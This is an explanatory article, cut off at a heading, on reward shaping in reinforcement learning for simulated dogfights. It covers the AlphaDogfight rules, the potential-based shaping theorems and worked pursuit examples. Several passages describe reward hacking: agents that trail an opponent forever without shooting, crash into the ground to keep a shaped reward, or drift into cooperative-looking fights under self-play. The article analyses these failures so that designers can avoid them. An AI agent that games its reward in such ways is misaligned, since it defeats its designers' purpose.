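# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning for air combat: faster learning and distorted behaviour

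## A dogfight as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number its designers define. If they reward only the final result, an untrained agent can make a great many attempts without receiving any reward to learn from. A common remedy is reward shaping, in which the designers add smaller rewards for conditions that usually come before success. This suits air combat because pilots can say what a good position looks like long before anyone fires. The added rewards can make learning much faster, but they can also teach the agent behaviour its designers did not intend.

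A dogfight is a close-range fight between aircraft within sight of each other, in which each side manoeuvres to get behind the other. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) traces dogfighting to the First World War and lists some of its old principles, such as balancing airspeed against altitude and not overshooting the opponent. The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020 turned it into a learning problem with fixed rules. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organised the trials, in which software agents from eight teams competed in a simulator built by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

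### The rules of the simulated fight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules from the perspective of one competitor, Lockheed Martin. Two F-16 fighters start with a health of 1.0 each. The open-source flight model JSBSim computes how both aircraft move, and each agent sets its ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. A fight lasts at most 300 seconds, so an agent may have to make 15,000 decisions in a row. If both aircraft survive that long, the fight is a draw.

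Nobody fires any bullets. The gun is a region of space, the weapons engagement zone: a cone 2 degrees across that extends from the aircraft's nose and counts only between 500 and 3,000 ft. While the opponent is inside it at a distance of $d$ feet, the opponent loses health at this rate:

$$\text{damage per second} = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

At 1,000 ft this comes to 2000/2500, or 0.8 per second, so 1.25 seconds of steady aim destroy an undamaged aircraft. At 2,500 ft the rate is 0.2 per second, and destroying the aircraft takes five seconds. The rate rises to 1.0 per second at 500 ft, then drops to zero at any closer range.

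The only other way to lose is to fly below 1,000 ft, the hard deck, which forfeits all of an aircraft's health. An agent can therefore win without aiming if its opponent flies too low.

Each agent receives the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health without sensor noise. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written by the simulator's builders, lists this perfect information among the unrealistic characteristics of the winning agents.

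The simulator also computes a score. As Pope and colleagues give it, the score is the average, over the full 300 seconds, of the damage that the opponent has suffered up to each moment, and it is zero if the agent itself dies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{300}\int_0^{300} d_{\text{opp}}(t)\,dt \quad \text{if } d_{\text{self}} < 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $d_{\text{opp}}$ and $d_{\text{self}}$ are the damage to the opponent and to the agent. If the opponent's damage counts as staying at 1 after a kill, an agent that instantly kills an undamaged opponent scores 0.8 at 60 seconds and 0.2 at 240 seconds. The score therefore depends heavily on speed, although DeMay and colleagues report the tournament's knockout matches simply as kill ratios.

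### From flying to learning

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation at one moment, which here means the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. The action is the setting of the four controls. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps a state to an action or to a probability for each possible action. After every action the simulator moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which may well be zero.

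The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all later rewards with a deduction for delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Lockheed Martin's team set it to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away keeps 61 per cent of its value, and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1 per cent. The part of their agent that switched between policies decided only ten times a second, so for that part a reward ten seconds away kept 37 per cent. At either rate, a reward at the end of a five-minute fight would have no practical weight in its first minute.

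The agent learns which actions lead to high returns by trying them. Exploitation means repeating the actions that have worked so far, and exploration means trying others that may turn out better or worse. A simple way to mix them is to act at random a small fraction of the time and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated return. An agent that explores too little in a dogfight may settle on the first manoeuvre that keeps it alive and never discover how to attack.

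The opponent is part of the environment too. A scripted opponent is easy to build, but a policy trained against it can learn to beat that script and nothing else. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. DeMay and colleagues describe their laboratory's system, which stores past agents, estimates each one's skill with the Elo ratings used in chess, and picks stronger agents more often as opponents. When the newest agent reaches a set win ratio, the system adds a copy of it to the store and training continues. This supplies opponents of about the right difficulty, but it does little for the very first games, because neither agent can aim yet and they have nothing to learn from each other.

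### Why random flying earns almost nothing

A rough calculation shows how rare a hit is. Suppose the agent's nose points in a random direction, with every direction equally likely. A cone 2 degrees across covers about 1/13,000 of all directions. A full-length fight has 15,000 steps, so the agent can expect to point at the opponent for about one of them, and the opponent must also be between 500 and 3,000 ft away at that moment. One step in the zone does at most 0.02 damage. In real flight the nose swings smoothly, so moments of aim come in clumps and many fights have none. Sometimes the opponent will accidentally fly through the hard deck and lose, but the agent learns nothing about shooting from such a win.

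Such rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, are called sparse. When a reward does arrive, the agent also has to work out which of several thousand earlier actions led to it. Game researchers encountered both problems independently. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that had to find an enemy in a first-person shooting game, aim, and hit it with a slow rocket. The researchers judged that a reward based on the score alone would come too rarely and too late, so they added small rewards for picking up items and small penalties for losing health or ammunition.

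One response to sparse rewards is to improve exploration. Several air-combat agents, including Lockheed Martin's, learn with an algorithm called soft actor-critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates the return that will follow from an action in a given state. Training moves the actor towards actions with high estimated returns. "Soft" refers to a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices. The agent maximises the expected sum of $r + \alpha H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the policy in the current state and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. A later version of the algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ during training to keep entropy above a minimum. The bonus keeps the policy varied where no action earns much, but still lets it commit to an action that earns a lot. The algorithm also stores past steps and learns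 from them repeatedly, which saves simulation time. Soft actor-critic widens the search but does not enlarge the gun zone, and Lockheed Martin's team also used shaped rewards.

### Two angles that fill the gap

Pope and colleagues describe the geometry of a fight with two angles, each between 0 and 180 degrees. The track angle is the angle between the agent's nose and the centre of the opponent's aircraft. The adverse angle is the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent's aircraft, so that zero means directly behind the opponent. The extreme cases look like this:

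| Position | Track angle | Adverse angle | Who can hit, if in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behind the opponent, nose on it | 0° | 0° | Agent only |
| Head-on, nose to nose | 0° | 180° | Both |
| Tail to tail, flying apart | 180° | 0° | Neither |
| Opponent behind the agent, nose on it | 180° | 180° | Opponent only |

The simplest shaping terms that the team used are penalties in proportion to these angles. With track angle $\theta$ and adverse angle $\phi$, they can be as plain as

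$$r_\theta = -\frac{\theta}{180}, \qquad r_\phi = -\frac{\phi}{180}.$$

An agent whose nose is 90 degrees off target then receives a penalty of 0.5 at every step, and one that is 30 degrees off receives a penalty of 0.17. Each degree of turn towards the opponent immediately improves the reward at any distance, and even random flying produces many such changes. The agent no longer has to reach a narrow cone by chance to learn that turning left helped.

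The track-angle penalty is zero when the agent points at its opponent from behind, but also when the two aircraft are nose to nose and both can fire. The adverse-angle penalty favours a safe position behind the opponent, regardless of where the agent is pointing.

Other research groups use other names. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the track angle the "antenna train angle" and use "aspect angle" for the position relative to the opponent. Definitions also differ slightly. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) measures the antenna train angle from the aircraft's direction of travel instead of from its nose, and in a hard turn the nose does not point exactly where the aircraft is going.

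Another way to fill the gap is a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts easy and approaches the real fight step by step. DeMay and colleagues preferred this to shaping and combined it with self-play. They think a well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary. Designing one still takes expert knowledge, but that knowledge goes into the choice of tasks instead of the reward.

How sparse the reward is also depends on the gun that the simulator models. In the dogfight simulator used by Selmonaj and colleagues, the gun zone reaches 3.5 km and spans 8 degrees, against about 0.9 km and 2 degrees in the AlphaDogfight simulator. An aircraft inside the larger zone has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed at every simulation step. By the same rough calculation as before, an aircraft pointed in a random direction has its opponent within the gun's angle about 16 times as often. A finding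 that agents can or cannot learn without shaping in one simulator may therefore be weak evidence about the other.

### Fights beyond visual range

Most modern air combat is fought beyond visual range with guided missiles, rather than in dogfights. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, such combat first appeared on a large scale in the Vietnam War and has gradually become the main kind. *BVR Gym* (2024), which presents a training simulator for it, attributes the change to better sensors, weapons and communications. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, name the features that make it hard for reinforcement learning: the agent sees only part of the situation, its decisions play out over a long time, it must manage speed and height as resources, and it has few weapons.

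These features change what a shaping term has to do. A gun does damage as soon as the aim is right, but a missile takes time to arrive, and the agent may have to defend itself in the meantime. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* gives a reward of 1,000 for a victory and a penalty of 1,000 for a defeat, both only at the end. It also gives a continuous reward for a good angle and distance, and a penalty while a missile is approaching. The stated reason is that rewarding only the final result often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable. The paper also notes that Piao and colleagues had earlier trained agents for missile combat on kill results alone, so sparse rewards make learning slow and unreliable but not always impossible.

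### Purpose, score and training reward

The simulated AlphaDogfight Trials prepared for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which DARPA (2020) said was meant to automate air-to-air combat and build human trust in AI, so that people and machines would work better together. DARPA (2019) had earlier said it hoped trusted AI would handle lower-order tasks while pilots concentrated on strategy.

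The score captures only part of this. In the formula above, damage to the agent does not affect the score until it reaches 1. An agent that finishes with 2 per cent of its health therefore scores the same as an undamaged one that did equal damage to the opponent equally early. No air force would regard those two fights as equally good, and a pilot would have reason to distrust a wingman that treated them as equal.

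The agent maximises its training reward, which can in turn differ from the score. With this in mind, Pope and colleagues let terms resembling the damage formula dominate the reward for the part of their agent that switches between policies, and kept the track-angle penalty small. If a training reward consisted only of the two angle penalties, an agent that followed its opponent at 5,000 ft, directly behind and with its nose on target, would incur no penalty, the best possible result under that reward. It would also do no damage, and the fight would end in a draw. This is an artificial case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high training reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Most designers would anticipate this problem and add a term for distance or hits, but the equivalent mistake is much harder to spot in a sum of eight or ten terms.

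DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping tends to encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game. They add that it limits an agent's ability to find the best policy, because the developer has specified part of the solution in advance. The second claim is too broad, since one form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the angle penalties above do not have that form.

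## What can be proved about shaped rewards

A bonus for a good position can make holding the position worth more than winning from it. Suppose that a kill pays 10 and ends the fight, and that the designers add 0.2 for every step that leaves the agent directly behind its opponent. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is already there and trails its opponent forever earns

$$0.2 + 0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.99^2 \times 0.2 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.99} = 20.$$

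Shooting immediately earns only 10. If the agent trails for $n$ steps and then shoots, it earns $20 - 10 \times 0.99^n$, which grows with every step it waits. The best policy under this reward therefore never shoots. A time limit would hardly help, because an agent with perfect aim would do best to trail until the last step and shoot then.

Better training cannot fix this, because the agent is already maximising the reward its designers specified. The designers could shrink the bonus, but they would have to know how small it must be. They could also use a kind of shaping term that cannot change the best policy, whatever its size.

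### Paying for changes in position

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which shaping terms are safe in this sense. They modelled the learning problem as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which gives every state a number. For each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, the agent then receives an extra reward of

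$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The extra reward is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted by one step. Ng and his colleagues proved that the same policies are optimal with or without it. This holds for any potential the designer chooses, even a poor one.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a short derivation. Take any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up the extra rewards, each discounted to the start:

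$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The second also contributes $+\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, which the third removes. Sums that collapse in this way are known as telescoping sums. As long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, only one term survives:

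$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $G$ is the return without shaping and $G'$ the return with it. The agent cannot change the state it started from. Shaping therefore moves the return of every policy by the same amount, and a policy that was ahead of another stays ahead by the same margin.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, derives the result from Q-values instead. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is what the critic in soft actor-critic estimates, the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes it to

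$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The subtracted number is the same for every action in a given state, so the action that was best remains best. Klassen adds that this equation holds for any policy, and that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy whose return is 0.3 below the best possible before shaping is still 0.3 below the best possible after shaping.

The cancellation works only if the shaping term uses the same $\gamma$ as the learner. The cancellation also makes a potential useless by itself, because all policies would earn the same return if designers removed the reward for kills and left only the shaping.

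### The pursuer with a potential

The bonus for trailing can now be replaced with a potential. Let $\Phi$ be 5 when the agent is directly behind its opponent, and 0 in every other position and once the fight is over. The agent then receives these rewards, including the 10 for a kill:

| Step | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Getting behind the opponent | 0.2 | 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95 |
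| Staying there for one more step | 0.2 | 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 |
| Losing the position | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Killing the opponent from behind | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Getting behind the opponent now earns a large reward at once, which is what an untrained agent needs. Staying there costs a little, and the agent repays the rest when it leaves or when the fight ends. If it stays forever, the small costs add up to 4.95 and exactly use up the reward for arriving. If it stays for $n$ steps and then shoots, the shaping terms add up to

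$$4.95 - 4.95\,(1 - 0.99^n) - 5 \times 0.99^{n+1} = 0.$$

Every path from a neutral start gives the same total shaping reward, so only the reward of 10 for the kill can make one policy better than another. An agent behind its opponent earns 5 if it shoots now and $-0.05 + 0.99 \times 5 = 4.90$ if it waits one step first. Waiting lowers the return by 0.1, the same as without shaping, where the return would fall from 10 to 9.9.

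The penalty for leaving also stops the agent from collecting extra reward by repeatedly slipping out of position and back in, which it could do if it received 4.95 for arriving and lost nothing for leaving. Ng and his colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to terms without the potential form, and Klassen illustrates the problem with a simulated bicycle that earned reward by riding in circles.

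Pope and colleagues' penalty on the track angle $\theta$ can be converted in the same way, with $\Phi = -\theta/180$ as the potential. An agent that brings its nose from 90 to 80 degrees off target in one step then gains about 0.06, and it loses about 0.05 if it turns back. It is still rewarded immediately for the turn, but it no longer gains in total from keeping its nose on a distant opponent.

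### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and his colleagues also proved a converse, that for any shaping term without the potential form, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy look best. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, adapt the construction, which needs only three states. From the first state the agent can go straight to the third, where the task ends, or take a detour through the second. Suppose the shaping gives $\Delta$ more reward for the detour than for the direct route. A potential could not do this, because both routes start and end in the same state. Suppose also that the real task gives a reward of $\Delta/2$ for the direct route and nothing for the detour. The direct route is then better by $\Delta/2$, but shaping makes the detour look better by the same amount.

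The converse guarantees only that, for each such term, some task exists in which it does harm, and that may not be the task at hand. In the pursuit example, a bonus of 0.05 a step would make endless trailing worth 5, half as much as a kill, so the agent would still shoot at the first opportunity. The bonus becomes harmful only above 0.1 a step. Ordinary bonuses can therefore be safe, but designers have to get the sizes right for every situation the agent might reach, which is simple to calculate only in an example as small as this one.

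### The end of the fight

If a fight ends after $T$ steps, the telescoping sum stops early and its last term has no partner:

$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T).$$

The agent can influence how and when the fight ends, so the leftover term can change the best policy unless it is zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) addressed this problem, and the remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Lu and colleagues include this condition in their definition of potential-based shaping. The value of a final state is zero by convention because no rewards follow it, so the relation between shaped and unshaped values can hold there only if the potential is also zero.

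This is an easy mistake to make in a dogfight simulator. A program will usually compute the potential from the positions of the two aircraft, and they still have positions in the last frame. Suppose the agent in the example is behind its opponent and just above the hard deck, and that a crash costs it nothing except the chance of a kill. If the last frame keeps its potential of 5, crashing on the next step costs only 0.05. Killing the opponent $n$ steps from now is worth

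$$-5 + 5 \times 0.99^{n} + 10 \times 0.99^{n-1}.$$

Once the kill is more than about 110 steps away (2.2 seconds at 50 steps a second), the value of pursuing it falls below the value of crashing. The best policy is then to fly into the ground while still in a good position. If the final potential is zero, the crash incurs the full penalty of 5, and the kill is better however long it takes.

Adding a constant $c$ to the potential can cause similar trouble. If it is added to every state, including final ones, it changes the return of a fight by $-(1-\gamma^T)c$, so a positive constant favours short fights and a negative one favours long ones. The constant does no harm if the potential of final states stays at zero.

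### A potential as an opening guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a potential does the same job as the estimates a learner starts with. His proof uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every action in every state. After each step it computes the error

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

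and moves the old estimate by a fraction of it, the learning rate. The error compares the old estimate with the reward that has just arrived plus the best estimate for the new state.

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives none but whose table starts higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state. If both go through the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts. In the pursuit example, suppose the shaped learner's table starts at zero. When this learner first gets behind its opponent, it receives 4.95, so its error is 4.95. The other learner receives nothing, but its table starts at 5 for the new position, so its error is $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$. The two tables therefore always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses by comparing actions within a state, including the usual ones that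 mix in some random actions, gives each action the same probability for both learners.

A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each position is, which the agent replaces as it gains experience, whereas an ordinary bonus stays in the reward until the designers remove it.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because both learners must see the same sequence of samples. The objection is weak for learners that store their estimates in a table, since both choose actions with the same probabilities and so are equally likely to meet any sequence. It is stronger for air-combat agents, which use neural networks. Correcting a network's estimate for one position shifts its estimates for others, and designers cannot simply set a starting value for each position. Wiewiora left continuous states as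 an open question. Devlin and Kudenko regard shaping as the more practical way to supply prior knowledge when starting values are hard to set.

### Whether learning gets faster

The invariance theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora pointed out that a potential can even slow learning, because starting estimates strongly affect how long an agent takes to first reach a goal. If they are too low, that time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and actions have predictable results, it grows only polynomially, because the agent finds each action it tries worse than estimated and moves on to untried ones. An air-combat potential that undervalues the approach to a firing position could therefore keep an agent away from it.

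The ideal potential is $V^*$, the return that the best policy would earn from each state. In the pursuit example without a bonus, a position behind the opponent is worth 10, and a position one step away is worth 9.9. With these values as potentials, moving into position earns a shaped reward of $0.99 \times 10 - 9.9 = 0$, and shooting earns $10 - 10 = 0$. Waiting behind the opponent for a step earns $0.99 \times 10 - 10 = -0.1$. Every correct action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every wrong one has less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who already knew $V^*$ would not need to train the agent. Lu and colleagues conclude that designers should look for a good approximation.

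Ng and his colleagues tried such approximations on small grids, and Klassen describes the set-up. The agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one and received a reward of −1 for every step. Each move went in the intended direction with a probability of 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so the agent could expect to advance about 0.8 squares per step. The potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. The team also tested half that potential. In a harder version, the agent had to visit four flags in order on the way, and the potential rose with each flag. Ng and his colleagues reported substantial reductions in learning time in their 1999 paper. The flag version is closer to a dogfight, where an agent has to get behind its opponent, close the distance and then aim. But a grid is far simpler than a flight simulator, and its designers could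 calculate a nearly correct potential from the rules.

Even with a perfect potential, the benefit of shaping can depend on the starting values in the agent's table. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed this using $V^*$ as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. If the starting values are zero, a correct action's estimate stays at zero after the agent tries it, so the agent has no reason to prefer it to untried actions. If they are slightly below zero, the estimate rises above those of untried actions the first time the agent takes the correct action. The paper also adjusts the potential to get the same effect, which is useful when the starting values are hard to control.

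In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) prove that particular kinds of shaping reduce the number of samples an agent needs. Their analysis builds on novelty-based exploration, in which the agent receives a bonus for visiting states it has rarely seen. Shaping can help such an agent by indicating which unfamiliar states are worth exploring. They also report experiments in which shaping improved learning without lowering final performance.

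This result may not fully carry over to air combat. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* describes it as a result for model-based learners, which build an explicit model of how their actions change the world. Soft actor-critic builds no such model. The same paper cites work by Dann and colleagues on agents that usually take the action they rate highest and occasionally a random one. Potential-based shaping has no direct effect on how efficiently these agents learn, which depends instead on how optimistic their starting values are compared with the potential. No theorem here implies that a track-angle term will speed up a neural network's learning in a dogfight, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

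### Two agents that learn together

The theorem applies unchanged against a scripted opponent, because the script is part of the environment. In self-play the opponent's policy also changes, and each agent's best policy depends on the other's. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy.

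Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged. If the other players' policies are fixed, shaping changes one player's return by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever that player does, so its best response stays the same. This holds no matter how many players receive shaping. Lu and colleagues proved the same for games with any number of players, each with its own potential. They also proved the converse, that a shaping term of any other form can change the equilibria of some game.

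Most games have several equilibria, however, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach, because it changes what one agent tries early on and therefore what the others experience and learn. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small game for two Q-learning agents. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe state, where each agent is guaranteed 9, or to a risky one, where both choose between two actions. Each receives 10 if they choose the same action and loses 10 if they choose differently. Devlin and Kudenko trained each kind of agent 100 times, for 100,000 rounds each time.

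| Shaping | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | The best equilibrium, worth 10, in 72 per cent of cases |
| Potential that favours matching actions | The best equilibrium in 100 per cent |
| Potential that favours mismatched actions | The best equilibrium in 0 per cent; the agents settle for the safe 9 |
| Ordinary bonus of 30 for mismatched actions | The agents learn to mismatch and lose 10 each time |

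The ordinary bonus made mismatching an equilibrium, because $30 - 10$ is more than 10. The bad potential could not do this, but it led the agents to avoid the risky state. Agents with the bad potential also converged after about 10,000 rounds, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping, so fast convergence was not evidence that the shaping had helped.

Which equilibrium the agents reach matters less in a duel than in a team. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, and Lu and colleagues note that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected payoff. In a duel scored +10 for a kill and −10 for being killed, an agent therefore loses nothing against a perfect opponent by reaching a different equilibrium, although it may do better or worse against a flawed one. Two wingmen who must divide targets between them are more like Devlin and Kudenko's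 agents, and can get stuck in an inferior arrangement.

A bonus for pointing at the opponent can stop a duel from being zero-sum. Suppose each agent earns 0.2 for every step in which its nose is on the other aircraft, and the other agent loses nothing. Two aircraft approaching nose to nose outside gun range then each earn 0.2 per step at no risk. The game is now general-sum, meaning the rewards no longer cancel, and both agents can gain from long approaches and few kills. Self-play could gradually produce fights that look like cooperation.

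Subtracting each agent's bonus from the other's reward restores the zero sum, so two aircraft nose to nose earn nothing. But a pursuer would still earn 20 by trailing its opponent forever without shooting, and the only difference is that the opponent would lose 20. Deriving the shaping rewards from a potential solves both problems. The two agents' shaping rewards may not cancel at each step, but each agent's total depends only on the starting position, so neither can gain by prolonging the fight.

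*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) gives an air-combat example. A commander policy decides whether each aircraft should attack or escape. It receives 1 when its aircraft kills an opponent, −1 when its aircraft dies, and 0.1 whenever it orders an attack from a favourable angle on an opponent less than 5 km away. The discount factor is 0.95, so a commander that could collect the 0.1 at every decision forever would earn $0.1/0.05 = 2$, twice the reward for a kill. Fourteen such decisions in a row are worth slightly more than an immediate kill.

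The bonus lacks the potential form, and the formula has no matching penalty for the opponent. But the commander probably has little opportunity to exploit the bonus, because it earns it only by ordering an attack, and a separate policy, already trained to fight, then does the flying and shooting. The arithmetic shows that the reward allows exploitation, but not whether the trained commander exploited it.

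### A distance term without the discount factor

A term can resemble potential-based shaping and still miss the exact form. Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, trained a drone to reach a target area without being detected by five hostile drones, a task closer to infiltration than to a dogfight. Their reward includes a term that they describe as potential-based:

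$$-\lambda\,(d_t - d_{t-1}),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the target after step $t$ and $\lambda$ is a weight. The natural potential here is $\Phi = -\lambda d$, which rises as the drone approaches. The theorem then requires the term

$$\gamma\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1}) = -\gamma\lambda d_t + \lambda d_{t-1}.$$

Fu and Yang's term lacks the $\gamma$. Subtracting the correct term from theirs leaves

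$$-(1-\gamma)\,\lambda\, d_t.$$

This leftover is a penalty at every step for being far from the target, and its total depends on the route. With their discount factor of 0.99, it equals 1 per cent of $\lambda d_t$, which can exceed the reward for progress. Their drone flies at 25 metres a second. If a step lasts one second and distances are in kilometres, a drone heading straight for the target receives $0.025\lambda$ per step from the term as written. At 5 km from the target, the leftover is $0.05\lambda$, twice as much.

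The distance penalty favours routes that close the distance early over routes that first go around enemy radar. Whether it changes the best route depends on how $\lambda$ compares with the penalty for detection. The distance penalty may be useful, since the drone is supposed to arrive quickly. Fu and Yang report that their full system succeeded in 88 per cent of test runs and a standard learner in 64 per cent, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance penalty.

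As well as putting $\gamma$ back, one would have to set the potential to zero in the states where the mission ends. The distance is usually above zero there, because the mission counts as a success within 1 km of the target, and it can be much larger after a failure.

### Optimal policies and trained networks

Researchers sometimes state the theorem more strongly than Ng and his colleagues proved it. Mollinga and van Hoof (2020) write in *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* that the policy that results from potential-based shaping is consistent with the one learned without it. The proof covers only the policies that are optimal under each reward. Training may stop before it reaches an optimal policy, so two runs can end with different policies even when they share an optimum.

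An oversized potential can greatly delay learning of the best policy. If the potential behind the opponent in the pursuit example is raised from 5 to 50, the best policy is still to shoot at once, but a Q-learning agent behaves as if its initial estimate of that position's value were 50. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a correct estimate of 10 for shooting, the agent lowers its estimate for trailing by 0.001 per cent with each step of trailing. It needs about 160,000 such steps, or 54 minutes of simulated flight, before its estimate for shooting is the higher one. If training stops earlier, the agent trails and does not shoot, even though the reward provably favours shooting.

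The proof still holds under some conditions of real training. Soft actor-critic's entropy bonus is a separate term in the sum, so the potentials still cancel. Devlin and Kudenko expect the same arguments to hold when agents see only part of the situation, as in combat beyond visual range, provided that the potential depends on what they observe. The theorem does not cover changing the shaping during training, so designers who fade out a bonus are relying on experiment.

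*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot, which has many more dimensions than the grids used in most earlier tests. The potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster, but they were much less sensitive to how heavily the designers weighted them. The theorem would lead us to expect this lower sensitivity, because changing the weight of a potential does not change the best policy, as changing the weight of an ordinary bonus can. For an air-combat team with ten terms to balance, the lower sensitivity may be a better reason to use potentials than faster learning.

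## Simulation experiments comparing sparse and shaped rewards

Testing whether a shaping term helps requires training the same agent on the same task with and without it, and scoring both versions the same way. Many air-combat papers, including Fu and Yang's, change the algorithm or the network along with the reward, so their results don't show whether the shaping itself helped. A few studies come closer to a controlled comparison. *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (2015), one of the earlier ones, compared a reward computed from the probability of a kill with one built from domain knowledge.

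### A position score shifted below zero

In a 2019 paper on reward structures for simulated air combat, Kurniawan and colleagues found that agents learned faster when 0.5 was subtracted from the reward at every step. *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning* (Kurniawan, Vamplew and colleagues, 2020) cites this result and uses the shifted reward for every agent in new experiments.

The 2020 experiments ran in Ace Zero, a simulator from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Two aircraft fly in a flat plane, without altitude. At each step the agent can turn 10 degrees left or right, change its speed by 10 per cent, or do nothing. It has to get behind the other aircraft and stay there, and neither side shoots. The reward comes from the McGrew score, which multiplies an angle part by a distance part:

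$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1-\frac{\phi}{180}\right)+\left(1-\frac{\theta}{180}\right)\right]\times e^{-|d-380|/900}$$

$\theta$ is the track angle, $\phi$ is the adverse angle and $d$ is the distance in metres. The score is 1 when the agent is 380 m directly behind its opponent and pointing at it, and 0 when the opponent is directly behind the agent and pointing at it.

The score multiplies an angle term by a distance term, so a good angle cannot make up for a bad distance. An agent that trails its opponent at 5,000 ft scores 0.28, and after the subtraction it loses 0.22 at every step until it moves closer. Angle penalties alone would not discourage it from staying at that distance.

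The gun range used by Kurniawan and colleagues runs from 153 to 914 m, so its midpoint is about 534 m. They give the midpoint as 380 m, which is half the width of the range. The error probably does little harm, since 380 m is also within gun range and an agent at 534 m still scores up to 0.84. But the agent will learn to fly to whatever distance the formula rewards most, whether or not the designers intended it.

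Subtracting a constant cannot change which policy is best here, because every simulated fight lasts exactly 700 steps and so every policy loses the same total reward. It can still change how the agent learns. If the critic's estimates start at zero and all rewards are positive, almost any action turns out better than estimated at first, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat it, even if it let the opponent get behind. After the subtraction, positions that score below 0.5 bring a negative reward, and the agent learns to avoid the actions that lead to them.

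Wiewiora's result about starting values supports the same conclusion. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 0.5 per step has much the same effect as starting every estimate at 50 and leaving the reward unchanged. When estimates start that high, the agent lowers them for mediocre positions after trying them, so it keeps trying others.

### How much luck there is in training

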